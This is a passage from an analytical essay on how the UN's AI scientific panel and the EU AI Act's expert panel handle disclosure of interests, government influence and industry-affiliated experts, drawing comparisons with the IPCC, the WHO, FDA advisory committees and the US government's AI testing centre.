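Bengio belongs to both the UN and European panels, and the difference between their disclosure rules is awkward for the UN. Article 68 of the EU AI Act requires every expert on the European panel to publish a declaration of interests, whereas the declaration he owes the UN can remain unpublished.

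The best argument for confidentiality is that the IPCC has assessed a politically bitter subject for decades without publishing its authors' disclosure forms. People may also declare more when they know that only a committee will read their forms, and some members of the UN's AI panel come from countries where publicity about money or foreign contacts could be dangerous. But the IPCC makes up for the secrecy with a standing committee and written rules. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments failed to agree on such rules for the AI panel and instead adopted a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own procedures.

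The WHO's secrecy about its advisers during the 2009 swine flu pandemic contributed to many people's suspicion that commercial interests had influenced its decisions. It withheld the names of the experts on its emergency committee, saying that it wanted to protect them from outside pressure. In June 2010, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *British Medical Journal* that some experts who had written the WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had taken money from companies that made flu drugs and vaccines. The WHO later released the committee members' names and interests. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions, but criticised how it had handled disclosure.

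The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for the world's science academies, also warns that allegations can undermine the report of a fully competent panel. Tucker and colleagues recommend the fullest kind of disclosure for the AI panel, with a standing committee and recusal rules for handling what members declare. A reasonable version would publish each member's employers, grants and relevant shareholdings in broad bands, and keep family details and exact sums private.

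### Independence from governments

Governments, as well as company money, can threaten the independence of a panel that judges AI, because they have companies to promote and policies to defend. Oweke, who negotiated at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, reports that negotiators easily agreed to keep the panel independent of big technology companies but found it harder to agree on independence from governments. His bloc wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

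The AI panel seems to have more control over its text than the IPCC has. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, so an oil-exporting country can argue about a sentence on oil. The UN says it doesn't review or approve the panel's findings, and the panel wrote in its report that it had full discretion over the content. Tucker and colleagues still thought it unclear whether governments could filter what the panel publishes. Bengio argued at the launch that making policy recommendations would politicise the work and "pollute" the panel's ability to supply evidence, so he and Ressa declined to say whether an international body should test new models.

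Governments also influence the panel in other ways. They appointed its members, and three governments help to fund it. The UN's digital office, which has its own policy aims, coordinates the panel's secretariat, although the UN says that the secretariat doesn't direct the science. The General Assembly can also change the panel's terms of reference in a review planned for 2027. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report, the panel's first full one, should be ready for a meeting of governments that May, so governments may decide on the panel's future in the same year that it delivers the report. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooled contributions and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat, which would address the concerns about funding and staff but not those about the review.

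In the United States, the question concerns the government's own AI testing centre, a Commerce Department body now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) said on 12 October, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

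In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that President Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks went on to co-chair.

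CAISI was never strictly independent of the president, because the Commerce Secretary answers to him. Its leadership was already unstable. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. Reporting straight to the White House still matters because it leaves fewer people between a tester and a political adviser. An informal arrangement is worse than a formal one in that it may leave no record of who asked for a change.

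The centre has also stopped publishing its research, which is probably the more serious problem. By August members of Congress were asking why its reports on the safety of AI systems no longer appeared. Nobody has shown that the White House ordered this. But while the results stay private, outsiders can't check whether anyone changed a finding before it reached the president's advisers. A law requiring the centre to publish its results within a fixed time, with dangerous details removed, would protect its findings better than moving its staff back to the Commerce Department. It would also protect the White House from false accusations of tampering.

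### Barring experts or hearing them as witnesses

Strict limits on membership can exclude people with knowledge that nobody else has. This problem may be growing for AI. Wan and colleagues found that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use the models. Company employees often know more about these subjects than academics do.

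Employees usually have to keep their company's secrets, so an insider on a panel can't necessarily share what they know. The panel gets good judgement about which claims are plausible, but it probably won't get the training data. Admitting an insider also gives them a part in drafting conclusions about their own company.

The European Union decided that this drawback was too great. Its rules for the AI Act's panel, *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), bar experts from working for an AI provider during their term or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The four scientists from large American technology companies on the UN panel would have to change jobs to serve on the European one. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, wanted to go further. Its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* argued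 that the panel should avoid any appearance of a conflict. That standard would be hard to meet in a field where so many academics have worked with companies, and an unfair accusation could disqualify someone.

There is some evidence from medicine on how excluding people with conflicts of interest would affect a panel's votes. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings of drug advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration. At 73 per cent of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict, but recusals were very rare. Excluding the votes of people with conflicts would usually have made the margin less favourable to the drug, but it would not have changed the majority decision in any vote the researchers examined.

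Those results partly support both sides, since the committees could have managed without the conflicted votes, and the votes did little visible harm. But vote counts can't show what those members contributed to the discussion or whether they persuaded anyone.

A third option is to hear experts with conflicts of interest as witnesses. The WHO's cancer agency, which decides whether substances cause cancer, calls them invited specialists. They can attend its meetings and answer questions, but they don't draft the parts that interpret the cancer evidence or take part in the final evaluation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended something similar before the UN panel existed. The proposed panel's central committee would have had no members with direct ties to industry or government, and companies would have given their views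 through a separate council. Each working group could have included up to three specialists with industry ties.

Hearing experts as witnesses keeps most of their knowledge and lets readers see which claims came from a company. But a witness answers only the questions the panel thinks to ask and may leave out whatever is inconvenient. Panel members who have never trained a large model may not notice what is missing. Some of the best specialists may also refuse to take part if they can't help write the conclusions.

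The UN was better placed than most bodies to apply strict limits, since it received about 65 applications for every seat. It could very likely have found four more qualified people outside the large companies. Keeping a balance between regions would have been harder. In countries with few well-funded universities, a company laboratory may be one of the few places to do advanced research, so a ban on company employees might have given more seats to professors in rich countries. The Microsoft scientist on the panel, for example, is Ethiopian and runs a laboratory in Kenya.

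The members' terms run until February 2029, so replacing them now would be harder than changing their roles, since the panel writes its own procedures. Before the 2027 report, it could let members who work for AI developers advise on the chapters about frontier models but not draft them or decide their conclusions.
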